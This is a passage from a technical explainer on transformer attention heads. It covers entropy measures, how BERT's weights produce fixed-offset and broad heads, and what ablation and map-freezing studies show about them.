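Normalising also creates a problem for heads with a fixed range. A head that averages 20 tokens around each word, for example, has an entropy of 3.00 nats whatever the input length. Its normalised entropy falls from 0.86 with 32 tokens to 0.48 with 512, which makes the head look more selective than it is on longer inputs. Raw entropy suits a head with a fixed range, and normalised entropy suits one that spreads over the whole input. When researchers don't know which kind they have, they can keep the input length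 constant.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of language models trained to reason, uses normalised entropy by default and checks its results with other versions of the measure. One keeps only the *k* largest weights, which removes the long tail of small weights. Another keeps only the first 256 positions, so the maximum entropy stops rising with input length beyond that point. Both rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1.

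The study also averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer before calculating entropy. This inflates the entropy, just as averaging over inputs does. For example, if each of 12 heads put all its attention on a different token, their averaged weights would have an entropy of 2.48 nats, although each head's own entropy would be 0. Clark and colleagues calculated entropy separately for each head, so their values are not comparable with entropies calculated from averaged layers.

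Averaging entropy over tokens can also hide a result, because [CLS] supplies only one of 128 rows. If a head's rows averaged 2 nats and the entropy from [CLS] then rose from 2 to 3.89, the head's average would rise by only 0.015 nats. The broad attention from [CLS] in BERT's last layer barely affects the average, so it is easy to miss unless its row is measured separately.

Halevi and colleagues found in BERT itself that summing attention maps over many inputs exaggerates a faint diagonal. Every head's summed attention centred on the diagonal or one step to either side, although the maps of single inputs had only small weights there.

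### What a broad head actually averages

How far a broad head's output departs from a plain average depends partly on how much the vector lengths vary. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this variation on the data that Clark and colleagues released, 992 sequences averaging 122 tokens. On average, the standard deviation within a head was 22% of the mean vector length. In the head with the most variation, in layer 2, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

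These vectors tended to be longer for rarer words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its average vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words such as "the" by shortening their vectors rather than by giving them lower attention weights.

Both correlations use averages over all heads. If they also hold in broad heads, the output of these heads is closer to an average of the rarer, more informative words than to a plain average of the sentence, though a map of their nearly uniform weights wouldn't show this.

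Vector lengths can also change how broad a head appears. Take the made-up head with 0.60 on [SEP] and the rest spread evenly, and suppose the vector at [SEP] is a tenth as long as the others. Multiplying weights by lengths gives 0.06 for [SEP] and 0.40 for the other tokens combined. After rescaling, [SEP] has 13% of the total, and the entropy is 4.60 nats, or 99 effective tokens instead of 13.6. The head contributes an almost even mixture of words to the model, though at less than half the strength it would have without [SEP].

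Entropy computed from raw attention weights is therefore likely to understate how many words contribute in the middle layers, where [SEP] takes most of the attention. In the first layer, which has the broadest heads, [SEP] matters less and entropy probably overstates the number, because the words' vectors differ in length and words with similar weights therefore contribute unequally.

### Entropy by layer in newer models

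The early layers also have high entropy in several left-to-right language models from the past two years. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They used 11 sets of tasks, whose inputs averaged from 78 to 3,760 tokens, and calculated normalised entropy for only the last token of each input.

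Entropy followed the same pattern across layers in all three models. It fell sharply in the first layers, rose gradually and then declined in the middle layers, and rose again in the deep layers before dropping at the end. The pattern was also similar across tasks, even though their inputs differed in length.

Chen and colleagues also mapped the entropy of every head. The maps of the two Qwen3 models looked very similar. Both models have 28 layers of 16 heads, although the larger model's internal vectors are twice as long. Llama 3.2, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, had a different map. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is closely related to the number of layers and heads. But the Qwen3 models have much else in common, including their developer and probably much of their training data, so the comparison can't show that the architecture explains the similarity.

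In Qwen3-0.6B, four heads had a normalised entropy above 0.5 on all 11 sets of tasks. Three were in the first layer and one in the second. This matches the location of BERT's broadest heads, but the threshold is fairly low, requiring only about nine effective tokens for a 78-token input. The maps also show these heads picking out relevant words from across the input, so their attention is broad but uneven.

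Disabling the four high-entropy heads lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32 to 7. The score was 29 with three low-entropy heads disabled, and ranged from 27 to 37 across four random selections of heads. Chen and colleagues took these results as evidence that high-entropy heads are essential for combining information.

The heads' depth may explain the result just as well as their breadth. Three of the four high-entropy heads were in layer 1, while the random selections together included only one head from that layer. One random selection included the high-entropy head from layer 2, and the GSM8K score stayed at 32 with that selection disabled. Separating breadth from depth would require disabling three less broad heads in layer 1.

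Chen and colleagues trained a 16-layer model from scratch, with 573 million parameters and a design like Llama's. All the heads in its first layer stayed close to the maximum entropy throughout training, so that layer was more uniformly broad than BERT's first layer, which contains a next-token head.

Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, measured attention entropy in a larger Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers, on Wikipedia text and film reviews. Averaged over all heads and tokens, entropy ranged from 16% to 62% of its maximum, depending on the layer. It started high, dipped around layers 7 to 9, recovered in the middle layers and fell again in the last quarter. For an input of 128 tokens, that range would correspond to about 2 to 20 effective tokens.

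*$S^3$* (2026) reports attention entropy of about 0.87 nats for the last four layers of Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 2.4 tokens. This agrees with the fall in entropy in the late layers. But 0.87 nats is 18% of the maximum for 128 tokens and about 10% for 4,000, so it can't be converted to a percentage of the maximum without the input lengths.

Cannistraci and Vogt focused mainly on transformers for tabular data, which spread attention far more evenly, with entropy averaging 81% to 95% of the maximum. Even so, consecutive layers mostly favoured different table rows. The researchers took the five rows with the largest weights in each head, pooled them across the heads of each layer, and found that the pooled sets overlapped by only 10% to 19% between neighbouring layers. Two layers can therefore have the same high entropy and still produce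 different averages.

The early fall in entropy in the language models may have a similar cause to the low entropy in BERT's middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examined several left-to-right models, including Bloom 1.7B and Qwen2 7B. The models gave the first token no attention until a few components of its internal vector became extremely large, after which it became a sink. The amount of mixing between tokens before that point hardly depended on the input, but the strength of the sinks in the middle layers did. If the same happens in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, the drop in entropy partly reflects attention moving to the first token, and needn't mean that heads have become more selective about words.

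### A conflicting claim about early layers

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a long mathematical introduction, states the opposite, that early layers tend to have lower entropy and later layers often have higher entropy. It attributes this to "empirical studies" but cites none and names no model. Elsewhere, it cites an analysis of BERT's heads, but for positional, syntactic and delimiter patterns rather than entropy.

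The claim conflicts with the measurements on BERT, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, so a difference between BERT and newer models doesn't explain the conflict. The claim may hold for some other model, and late layers can attend broadly from particular tokens, as BERT's last layer does from [CLS]. As a general rule, though, the opposite claim has more support.

One possible origin is a confusion between local and focused attention. The book describes attention in early layers as concentrated near the diagonal, which is true of many heads, and models the weights as a bell curve around the current token. But a bell curve with a standard deviation of five tokens has an entropy of about 3.03 nats, or 21 effective tokens. A head with these weights is local, but its entropy is almost as high as that of a head that puts half its weight on one neighbour and spreads the rest over a whole 128-token input.

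## How BERT's weights produce fixed offsets and even averages

The first layer is the easiest place to see how weights produce these patterns, because its input is still a sum of known vectors.

### Four terms in a first-layer logit

Let $w_i$ be the word vector of token $i$ and $p_i$ its position vector, and let the matrix $A$ combine a head's query matrix, its key matrix and the division by 8. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, expanded the logit into four terms:

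$$s_{ij} = w_i^\top A\, w_j + w_i^\top A\, p_j + p_i^\top A\, w_j + p_i^\top A\, p_j$$

The word-word term compares the two words. The word-position term can make a word attend more to certain positions in the input, and the position-word term can make a position attend more to certain words. The position-position term involves no words, so it is the same for every text.

In a fixed-offset head, the position-position term has to outweigh the other three. It also has to depend only on the offset $j - i$, or the head would attend to the previous token in one part of the input and to something else in another. A matrix with this property is a Toeplitz matrix. Each of its diagonals is constant, so for 128 tokens it has 255 separate values instead of 16,384. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change its softmax, so the rows only need to have the same shape around the current token.

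The two mixed terms seem to matter little. Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms for a trained BERT on a batch of sentences, and both mixed terms looked uniform. A uniform term cancels in the softmax, whatever its size. This is a judgement from plots, but their training experiment supports it. They trained two versions of BERT-base with separate matrices for words and positions. The version with all four terms averaged 83.64 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the version without the mixed terms averaged 83.81. Standard BERT scored 82.96.

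A further version dropped the mixed terms and treated [CLS] separately, and its position-position term could be plotted without any input text. Starting from random weights, its 12 heads had learned five patterns: previous token, next token, local, broad and global. Position alone is evidently enough for a model to learn previous-token, next-token and broad averaging heads.

The expansion leaves out three parts of BERT:

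- Segment vectors. With these, there are nine terms instead of four.
- Layer normalisation. BERT divides each token's summed vector by its standard deviation before the first layer. This scales the position-position term by an amount that depends on the words, so the term is not completely independent of the text.
- Biases, the constants that BERT adds to queries and keys. The key bias adds the same amount to every logit in a row and cancels. The query bias doesn't cancel, and it can make one token attractive to all the others.

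### Position vectors and distance

The inner products of BERT's position vectors don't have to depend on the distance between positions. In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) checked whether they do by plotting the inner product of every pair of position vectors as a matrix.

The matrices were close to Toeplitz in several models related to BERT, including RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT. The pattern was weaker in BERT, where it was much clearer among the first 128 positions than beyond them, as expected, since most of BERT's training used short inputs. In the versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters, positions 385 to 512 formed a uniform patch, so their vectors had probably received little training. In ALBERT, longer training brought the matrix closer to Toeplitz.

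These inner products can't explain a previous-token head by themselves. The inner product of $p_{57}$ and $p_{58}$ is the same in either order, so it doesn't distinguish the previous token from the next. The preference for the previous token has to come from the head's own matrix $A$.

Wennberg and Henter therefore also examined how position affects first-layer logits, though only in ALBERT-base, whose layers all share one set of weights. They replaced every word vector with the average over the vocabulary and plotted how the logits still varied with position for all 12 heads. The resulting matrices were again close to Toeplitz. Some heads peaked at short distances, such as the previous or next token, and others responded little or not at all to position.

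The plots include the two mixed terms, calculated with the average word. One is constant along each row, so it cancels in the softmax. The other raises the scores of certain positions for every query, which would produce vertical stripes. A matrix close to Toeplitz can have only faint stripes of this kind, so the position-position term probably accounts for most of the shape. Wennberg and Henter didn't report the same measurement for BERT's first layer, though it would be straightforward to make.

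A likely reason for the Toeplitz pattern is that a word's absolute position gives little information about the word. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* that the third word of a sentence can appear almost anywhere in a 512-token input, depending on where the input starts, while its distance from its neighbours stays the same.

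Other measurements suggest that BERT's position vectors encode position poorly. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, used linear regression to predict a position from its vector. The average error was 34 positions for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa and 1 for GPT-2. A classifier that predicted which of two positions came later was wrong 20% of the time for BERT and less than 2% for GPT-2. Each BERT vector resembled those of nearby positions, but the vectors had no clear long-range pattern.

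This doesn't rule out precise previous-token heads. The regression was tested on positions left out of the fitting, whereas a head uses the same position vectors it was trained on. A head also only has to match each token to the key one position earlier, which doesn't require working out that the token is at, say, position 58. Wang and Chen suggested that masked-word training makes precise absolute positions unnecessary, because the words on both sides usually provide enough context.

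### A rotation by one step

Sine and cosine vectors show how $A$ can introduce a direction. Suppose each position is a point on a circle, 30° further round than the one before:

$$p_i = (\cos 30^\circ i,\ \sin 30^\circ i)$$

The query matrix rotates this vector back by 30°, and the key matrix leaves it unchanged. The query at position $i$ is then equal to $p_{i-1}$, and the logit (ignoring the division by 8) is

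$$s_{ij} = p_{i-1} \cdot p_j = \cos\big(30^\circ (j - i + 1)\big)$$

The logit depends only on distance and is largest at $j = i - 1$, the previous token. In "Dogs chase cats", "chase" is at position 3 because [CLS] is at position 1. The vector for "chase" points to 90°, and its query is rotated back 30° to 60°, the direction of "dogs". Rotating the query forwards instead would produce a next-token head. Rotary models build rotations like these into every layer.

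With a single circle, the peak is blunt. "Dogs" has a logit of 1, but [CLS] and "chase" each have 0.87, so their attention weights are 0.27, 0.23 and 0.23. Adding two more circles, which advance by 90° and 150° per token, makes the peak much sharper. Each circle rotates back by its own per-token angle, and the logit is the sum of the three cosines.

| Offset from the current token | -3 | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
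|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with one circle | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Logit with three circles | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With three circles, "dogs" gets a weight of 0.83, but the pattern repeats every 12 tokens, so longer inputs need more circles. Each query and key in a BERT head has 64 numbers, enough for 32 circles. If the circles' steps are the odd multiples of 2.8125° (180°/64), the pattern repeats only every 128 tokens. One head can therefore produce a sharp previous-token pattern over 128 tokens, except that the first token, which has no predecessor, would attend to the last.

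BERT's learned vectors contain some wave-like structure, though they don't have to follow this scheme. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged a model's internal vectors at each position over many texts, so that differences between words largely cancelled out. The averages formed smooth curves in GPT-2 and a more complicated circular shape in BERT. On computer code, the lowest frequencies explained 99.5% of the similarity pattern between positions in GPT-2, but only 70.2% in BERT. Higher frequencies help separate neighbouring positions, as the extra circles do in the example, so BERT may produce sharp offsets more easily than GPT-2.

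### Inside BERT's next-token head

In *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* (2019), Vig examined the individual numbers in the queries and keys of the next-token head from the earlier visualisation. Vig multiplied the query for "the" by the key for the next word, "store", one component at a time, and most of the 64 products were strongly positive. For keys at other positions, positive and negative products partly cancelled.

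Vig compared queries at positions 2, 8 and 14, each paired with the key one place ahead, and found that a different set of components had the largest products each time. Vig's explanation was that the head has to match each query with a key at one of 512 possible positions, which would be difficult with only a few components.

In the circle example, too, the two components of query and key contribute different amounts to the previous token's logit at different positions: 0.25 and 0.75 at position 3, and 0 and 1 at position 4. Their sum stays at 1, so a logit can depend only on distance even when the contributions to it change. However, three positions in one example are too few to show that BERT's head works by rotation.

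### How large the logit differences must be

A fixed-offset head also needs a large enough gap between the logits. If one token out of 128 has a logit higher by $a$ and the other 127 are equal, its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^a}{e^a + 127}$$

A weight of one half requires $a$ = ln 127 = 4.84, and a weight of 90% requires $a$ = ln(9 × 127) = 7.04. BERT divides the product of query and key by 8, so the products must differ by about 39 and 56. Spread over 64 components, these differences average 0.6 and 0.9 per component, which fits Vig's finding that most components of the next-token head contribute.

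The required advantage grows with input length. A head with an advantage of 4.84 gives the previous token half its attention weight in a 128-token input, 80% in a 32-token input and 20% in a 512-token input. The same head could therefore pass the 50% threshold on Clark and colleagues' segments and fail on longer texts, even though its position-position term is unchanged.

The gap also determines how much the words can change the head's attention. If a head gives the previous token 90% of its weight and the word-word term raises one other token's logit by 5, the previous token's weight falls to 81% and the other token gets about 10%. A rise of 7.04 would make the two weights equal. The position-position term therefore "dominates" only if its advantage at the chosen offset is clearly larger than the differences the words can produce.

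A broad head, by contrast, needs logits that are close together. In a sequence of 128 tokens, if the highest and lowest logits differ by no more than ln 12.8 = 2.55, no token can get more than 10% of the weight, because the top token's weight is at most 12.8 times an even share of 1/128. The exact limit is slightly higher, at 2.65, and applies when all the other tokens have the same low logit.

A head can stay within the limit most simply by having small queries or keys, which keep all the products close to 0. Large products can also work if they are nearly the same for every key. The word-word term also has to be nearly constant across keys, so a lack of positional preference is not enough.

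A head can be broad even if some of its logits fall outside the limit. If 64 tokens have a logit of 0 and the other 64 have -10, each token in the first group gets about 1/64 of the weight, so the head is still broad over half the input.

Vig found a head much like this in BERT's first layer. It spread its attention fairly evenly over the words in the same sentence and gave little to the other sentence. Only two to four components dominated the logits. Their products were high when both words were in the same sentence and strongly negative when they were not. Vig traced this difference to the segment vectors, which the four-term expansion leaves out. The head only has to distinguish two segments, which may be why a few fixed components are enough here but not in the next-token head.

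### What an even average contains

If a head gives all $n$ tokens the same weight, its output at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_V x_j = W_V\, \bar{x}$$

$W_V$ is the value matrix and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the input vectors. The right side does not depend on $i$, so every token receives the same vector from the head. The tokens' vectors still differ afterward because the head's output is added to vectors that were already different.

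In the first layer, the mean is the sum of an average word vector, an average position vector and an average segment vector. For a single segment of fixed length, the last two are the same whatever the text. "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs" therefore give the same average if the model ignores capital letters. The output can reflect which words are present and in what proportions, and so the likely topic, but not which animal does the chasing. However, layer normalisation rescales each word vector together with its position vector, so moving a word can change the average slightly.

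A single word also has little influence on the average. In a 128-token input, each token gets 1/128 of the attention weight, so a rare name may barely affect the output unless its value vector is long. A topic that many words share is easier to recover because their contributions point in similar directions.

Models without position information show how much a text's words can convey when their order is unknown. Their attention can still select words by content, so they can do more than average all words evenly. Wennberg and Henter replaced every position vector in ALBERT with the average position vector and fine-tuned the model on several tasks. Compared with the normal model, the score fell from 90.3 to 89.0 on judging how similar two sentences are, from 92.9 to 85.1 on film-review sentiment, and from 83.8 to 78.8 on recognising whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the information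 for these tasks apparently doesn't depend on word order, although ALBERT had position vectors during its original training.

In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022), masked-word prediction depended more on word order as more tokens were masked. With a single token masked, a model without position information performed similarly to BERT. This makes sense because the remaining text offers fewer clues when more words are missing. When Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base without position vectors, training failed to converge, with the loss stuck at about 5.8.

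A broad head in a later layer can carry some information about order. If a previous-token head in layer 2 has added information about "dogs" to the vector at "chase", an average taken in layer 3 includes traces of that pair. The average doesn't show where the pair occurred, but it can help distinguish "dogs chase" from "cats chase". Broad heads in the first layer can't do this, because they work in parallel with that layer's next-token head and don't receive its output.

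### How position reaches layers 6 to 8

The first-layer expansion doesn't directly explain the three fixed-offset heads in layers 6, 7 and 8. BERT adds position vectors only at the input, so any position information in these layers has passed through at least five earlier layers.

BERT gets word order only from its position vectors. Without them, shuffling the input tokens would shuffle their output vectors in the same way. Left-to-right models have another source of word order, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes earlier experiments by Haviv and colleagues, in which a left-to-right model without position vectors still encoded position in its layers, while BERT without them did not.

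Using averages, Song and Zhong found that the positional part of BERT's vectors remains strong in the middle layers. They measured how much the positional part varies along its strongest direction and divided that by the same measure for the full vectors. On web text, the ratio was 0.47 at the input, between 0.95 and 0.98 in layers 5 to 8, and 0.60 in the last layer. On computer code, it peaked at 0.79.

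Neighbouring positions can be hard to tell apart even when the ratio is high. On web text, Song and Zhong estimated that the positional part effectively uses 9.2 directions at the input and 3.2 after layer 6. A few strong directions can separate the start of an input from its end while giving positions 57 and 58 nearly identical vectors. The inputs were 512 tokens long, so part of the strong positional component might come from the break at position 128 that Wang and Chen found in the position vectors.

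A direct test suggests that exact position becomes harder to recover in later layers. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, trained a simple classifier to find the *n*th token of a sentence from BERT's internal vectors, for *n* from 2 to 9. Accuracy was nearly perfect after each of the first three layers, but from layer 4 onwards it dropped sharply as *n* increased. They concluded that BERT discards much of its positional information between layers 3 and 4, possibly in favour of sentence structure. They also noted that the first few words of a sentence are easier to identify by their type, which could explain part of the difference between small and large *n*.

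These results fit the location of most fixed-offset heads. A head in layer 4 reads the output of layer 3, so the six fixed-offset heads in the first four layers receive vectors with nearly perfect position information. The other three receive vectors in which that information is less accessible.

Enough precise position information may remain for these three heads to use. Lin and colleagues' classifier had to identify a position from one vector with one fixed set of weights, whereas an attention head compares two vectors and can amplify small differences between neighbouring keys. Song and Zhong split the logits of later layers into four terms, as Ke and colleagues had done for the first layer, but used the positional averages in place of the original position vectors. In the heads they examined in GPT-2 and BLOOM, another left-to-right model, attention to neighbouring tokens came mainly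 from the position-position term. Like BERT, GPT-2 adds position vectors only at the input, so the same could be true of BERT, but nobody seems to have published this split for BERT's layer 6 to 8 heads.

Those layers may also change position information as they pass it on. In GPT-2, Song and Zhong found almost no similarity in direction between a token's input vector and its vector in any later layer, even though the positional averages kept their smooth shape, so the original vectors probably did not survive unchanged.

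A late head may also find the previous token by its content. Suppose a previous-token head in layer 4 has copied information about "dogs" into the vector at "chase". A head in layer 7 could turn that copy into a query and match it with the key at "dogs". Its attention map would look like a positional head's, although the logit came from the word-word term. Song and Zhong found that a similar kind of content matching explains how some GPT-2 heads attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current word.

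Repeated words could help separate the two explanations. In "the dog saw the cat", a purely positional head attends from "cat" only to the second "the". A head that matches content might divide its attention between both copies of "the", unless their vectors already differed enough by that layer.

Ke and colleagues' modified models are indirect evidence that BERT's later layers could benefit from more position information. These models supply position vectors to the attention logits of every layer, and they outscored standard BERT on GLUE. Ke and colleagues attributed the improvement to separate matrices for words and positions, but direct access to position in later layers may also have contributed.

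## What BERT loses when these heads are removed or frozen

When Guan and colleagues removed the diagonal heads from BERT-large, its accuracy on a question-answering test fell from 82.85% to 4.59%. Performance fell by only 8% on average when Hassid and colleagues replaced every attention map in six BERT-type models with a fixed one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because removing a head eliminates its output, while freezing its attention weights only stops them from varying with the input.

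### Four ways to disable a head

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits this method to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calculates this average separately for each position. Two other methods change only the attention weights. One gives every token the same weight, and the other uses a constant matrix of the head's average attention weights over many texts.

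The table shows what each method does to a previous-token head in "Dogs chase cats".

| Method | Attention weights | What "chase" receives from the head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | None | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | None | The same vector in every text |
| Uniform weights | 1/*n* for every token | An average of the whole sentence |
| Frozen average map | The head's average weights over many texts | Mostly information from "dogs", as before |

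The last row follows from splitting a head's output into two sums. If $C_{ij}$ is the average weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, then

$$o_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_j (\alpha_{ij} - C_{ij})\, v_j$$

Zero ablation discards both sums, while freezing discards only the right-hand one. If a head gives the previous token a weight of about 0.9 in every text, that sum is close to zero, so freezing hardly changes the head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses a similar split for mean ablation, which leaves a fixed vector, whereas the part left by freezing still depends on the words of the text.

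### Removing one type of head from BERT-large

Guan and colleagues used a version of BERT-large already fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are stretches of text in a given passage. They described each of its 384 heads with 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 SQuAD examples:

- Four numbers give the attention to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops.
- One gives the attention to the token itself.
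- Sixteen give the attention to other tokens by distance. Each covers a window one sixteenth of the input long, counted in both directions.

The 21 numbers sum to 1. A plot showed four groups of heads, and k-means then assigned each head to one of four clusters. The assignment was stable: at least 94% of heads stayed in the same cluster when k-means used random halves of the data. Three or five clusters were also stable, but Guan and colleagues couldn't interpret them.

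They then disabled one cluster at a time, without retraining, by setting its attention weights to 0 or making them uniform. The table gives the resulting accuracy on SQuAD. The intact model's accuracy was 82.85%.

| Cluster | Where the attention goes | Main layers | Heads | Accuracy when removed | Accuracy with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Distant words, little to special tokens | First | 100 | 79.92 | 74.68 |
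| Diagonal | Nearby words, some to special tokens | Almost all | 102 | 4.59 | 1.27 |
| Dense and vertical | Distant words and special tokens | Middle | 131 | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Vertical | Mostly special tokens | Higher | 51 | 81.42 | 53.17 |

The head counts are calculated from the published shares, which add up to only 98.99%. Three of the shares correspond to whole numbers of heads, but the 25.56% given for the diagonal cluster doesn't. The other clusters leave 102 heads for it, or 26.56%, so the published figure is probably a misprint.

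The number of heads removed can't explain the collapse. Removing the dense and vertical clusters eliminates 151 heads, but accuracy remains at 75.31%. Removing the mixed and vertical clusters eliminates 182 heads, almost half of the total, and leaves accuracy at 56.87%. The 102 diagonal heads evidently do something that the rest of the model can't replace without retraining.

The clusters differ in other ways, though. Diagonal heads occur in almost every layer, so removing them affects the whole model, while removing the dense heads mainly affects the early layers. The vertical heads probably add less in the intact model, because they attend mostly to tokens that tend to have short vectors.

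The diagonal cluster also includes more than fixed-offset heads. With a 160-token input, the nearest window covers ten tokens on each side, so a previous-token head, a next-token head and a head that averages 20 surrounding tokens would produce almost the same 21 numbers. The result shows that BERT-large depends on heads that attend to nearby words, but not how much of this dependence is on the immediate neighbours.

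Removing the diagonal cluster probably also weakens the model's ability to link verbs with their subjects and objects, since most of the syntactic heads that Pande and colleagues identified were local as well.

### Are the weights of broad heads trivial?

Replacing the attention weights of dense heads with uniform weights lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while removing the heads altogether lowered it by only 2.9, so the model worked better without these heads than with plain averages in their place. Guan and colleagues concluded that the attention values of dense heads are "trivial" because uniform weights lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. That drop is small compared with what the same change did to the diagonal heads, but if the values were trivial, making them uniform should have barely lowered accuracy.

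The paper doesn't explain this difference. One possible reason is that dense heads spread their attention over only part of the input, like the first-layer head in BERT-base that averages its own segment. Suppose a question has 12 tokens and its passage has 150. Such a head gives each question token an average of the question. With uniform weights over all 162 tokens, 93% of the average comes from the passage instead.

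The uniform average may also weaken other information. It adds the same vector to every token, and if that vector is long, the layer normalisation that follows shrinks the differences between tokens. A removed head avoids this problem because it adds nothing. The problem arises only if the value vectors share a direction, because vectors that point in unrelated directions have a short average.

Giving heads uniform weights left a lower score than removing them in all four clusters. The gap was by far the largest for the clusters that attend to special tokens, at 28 points for the vertical heads and 64 for the mixed cluster. This fits the idea that attending to [SEP] lets a head do nothing. If a head gives [SEP] 90% of its weight, uniform weights raise the share of ordinary words from 10% to nearly 100%, and a head that contributed almost nothing begins to add a lot to every token. Much of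 the damage from uniform weights probably comes from what the heads then add, because removing the mixed cluster left a score of 73.33%, while giving it uniform weights left 9.13%. Guan and colleagues instead took the 9.13% as a sign that the mixed cluster is crucial.

The experiment supports the claim that BERT-large can do without its dense heads with a small drop in performance on SQuAD. Giving each dense head its own average map would be a better test of whether the details of its weights matter.

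### Attention within and between sentences

Guan and colleagues also limited some heads to attention within a sentence and others to attention between sentences. They don't say whether the passage counts as one sentence or several.

| Restriction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Diagonal heads can't attend within a sentence | 16.96 |
| Diagonal heads can't attend to other sentences | 82.29 |
| Mixed heads can't attend within a sentence | 80.28 |
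| Mixed heads can't attend to other sentences | 77.95 |
| Only diagonal heads can attend within a sentence | 71.80 |
| Only mixed heads can attend within a sentence | 14.83 |
| Only diagonal heads can attend to other sentences | 10.11 |
| Only mixed heads can attend to other sentences | 75.54 |

"Mixed" refers to the dense and vertical cluster. The paper's text gives the first figure as 19.96%, but its table gives 16.96%. Either way, the diagonal heads depend on the words in their own sentence and lose almost nothing without the words outside it.

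The diagonal heads can even do most of the processing within sentences by themselves, since accuracy stays at 71.80% when the other 282 heads can attend only to other sentences. Attention between sentences depends mainly on the mixed cluster, and accuracy stays at 75.54% when only the mixed heads can attend across sentences. However, the other heads can largely replace them, since accuracy falls by only 4.9 points when the mixed heads are blocked from attending to other sentences.

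Question answering needs both local and long-range attention. To answer "Who chased the cats?", the model has to recognise local phrases such as "the dogs chased" and match the question to a distant part of the passage. A head that attends at a fixed offset can help with the phrase but not with the matching, because the position of the relevant part varies between examples.

### Freezing every map at its average

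Hassid and colleagues tested how much BERT-type models depend on attention weights that change with the input. They averaged each head's attention map over a set of texts and used that average for every input. They tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later model that handles position differently.

To measure what remained, they kept each model's weights fixed and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the vectors from all layers as input. They compared the original and frozen models on six tasks. With all maps frozen, performance fell by an average of 8% relative to the original models. With half of them frozen, performance barely fell, and BERT-base and DeBERTa-large improved in some cases.

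To choose that half, the researchers mixed each head's usual attention map with its constant one during a preliminary training run and let the model learn the proportions. They then froze the heads that relied least on the usual map. Freezing heads in the opposite order gave the worst results of the methods they compared, so some heads depend on the input much more than others.

For RoBERTa-base, Hassid and colleagues also tried constant matrices that did not depend on what each head had learned. One gave each token less weight the further away it was. The identity matrix made each token attend only to itself, and a matrix of zeros removed all the heads. The last column of the table, calculated from the scores, gives the average maps' improvement over having no heads as a share of the improvement from normal heads.

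| Task | Normal attention | Average maps | Weight falling with distance | Identity | No heads | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 25% |
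| Named entities (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 100% |

NER and POS are the clearest tests because the probe labels each token from that token's own vectors, so any information about its neighbours must have come through the attention heads. On NER, average maps recover nearly all of what the heads contribute, and a distance matrix that favours nearby tokens recovers more than half. The gap between them (0.89 and 0.77) may come partly from specialisation, because the distance matrix gives all heads the same pattern, while average maps preserve separate previous-token and next-token heads.

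In the other four tasks, the probe itself combines the vectors of all tokens, so it can pick up words such as "dreadful" without attention. This helps explain how a model with no working heads can still score 0.80 on sentiment.

Average maps do worst on MNLI, where the model must compare two sentences. They close only a quarter of the gap in RoBERTa-base and 13% in RoBERTa-large. Hassid and colleagues also trained the constant maps with the probe on the task's labels, but this raised RoBERTa-base only from 0.69 to 0.72. Matching words between sentences seems to need weights that change with the input, which agrees with Guan and colleagues' finding that diagonal heads can't link sentences.

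### How small is a loss of 8%?

The 8% figure understates the loss because it is measured relative to a score of zero, not the score a model would get by always choosing the more common answer. On MRPC, some of the frozen models came close to that second score. A model can therefore lose most of its useful information about paraphrases and still keep over 90% of its score.

Across the six tasks, RoBERTa-base lost a mean of 9.5% of its score with average maps and 26.5% with no heads at all. By this measure, the attention mechanism accounts for about a quarter of the score, and freezing the maps removes more than a third of that contribution.

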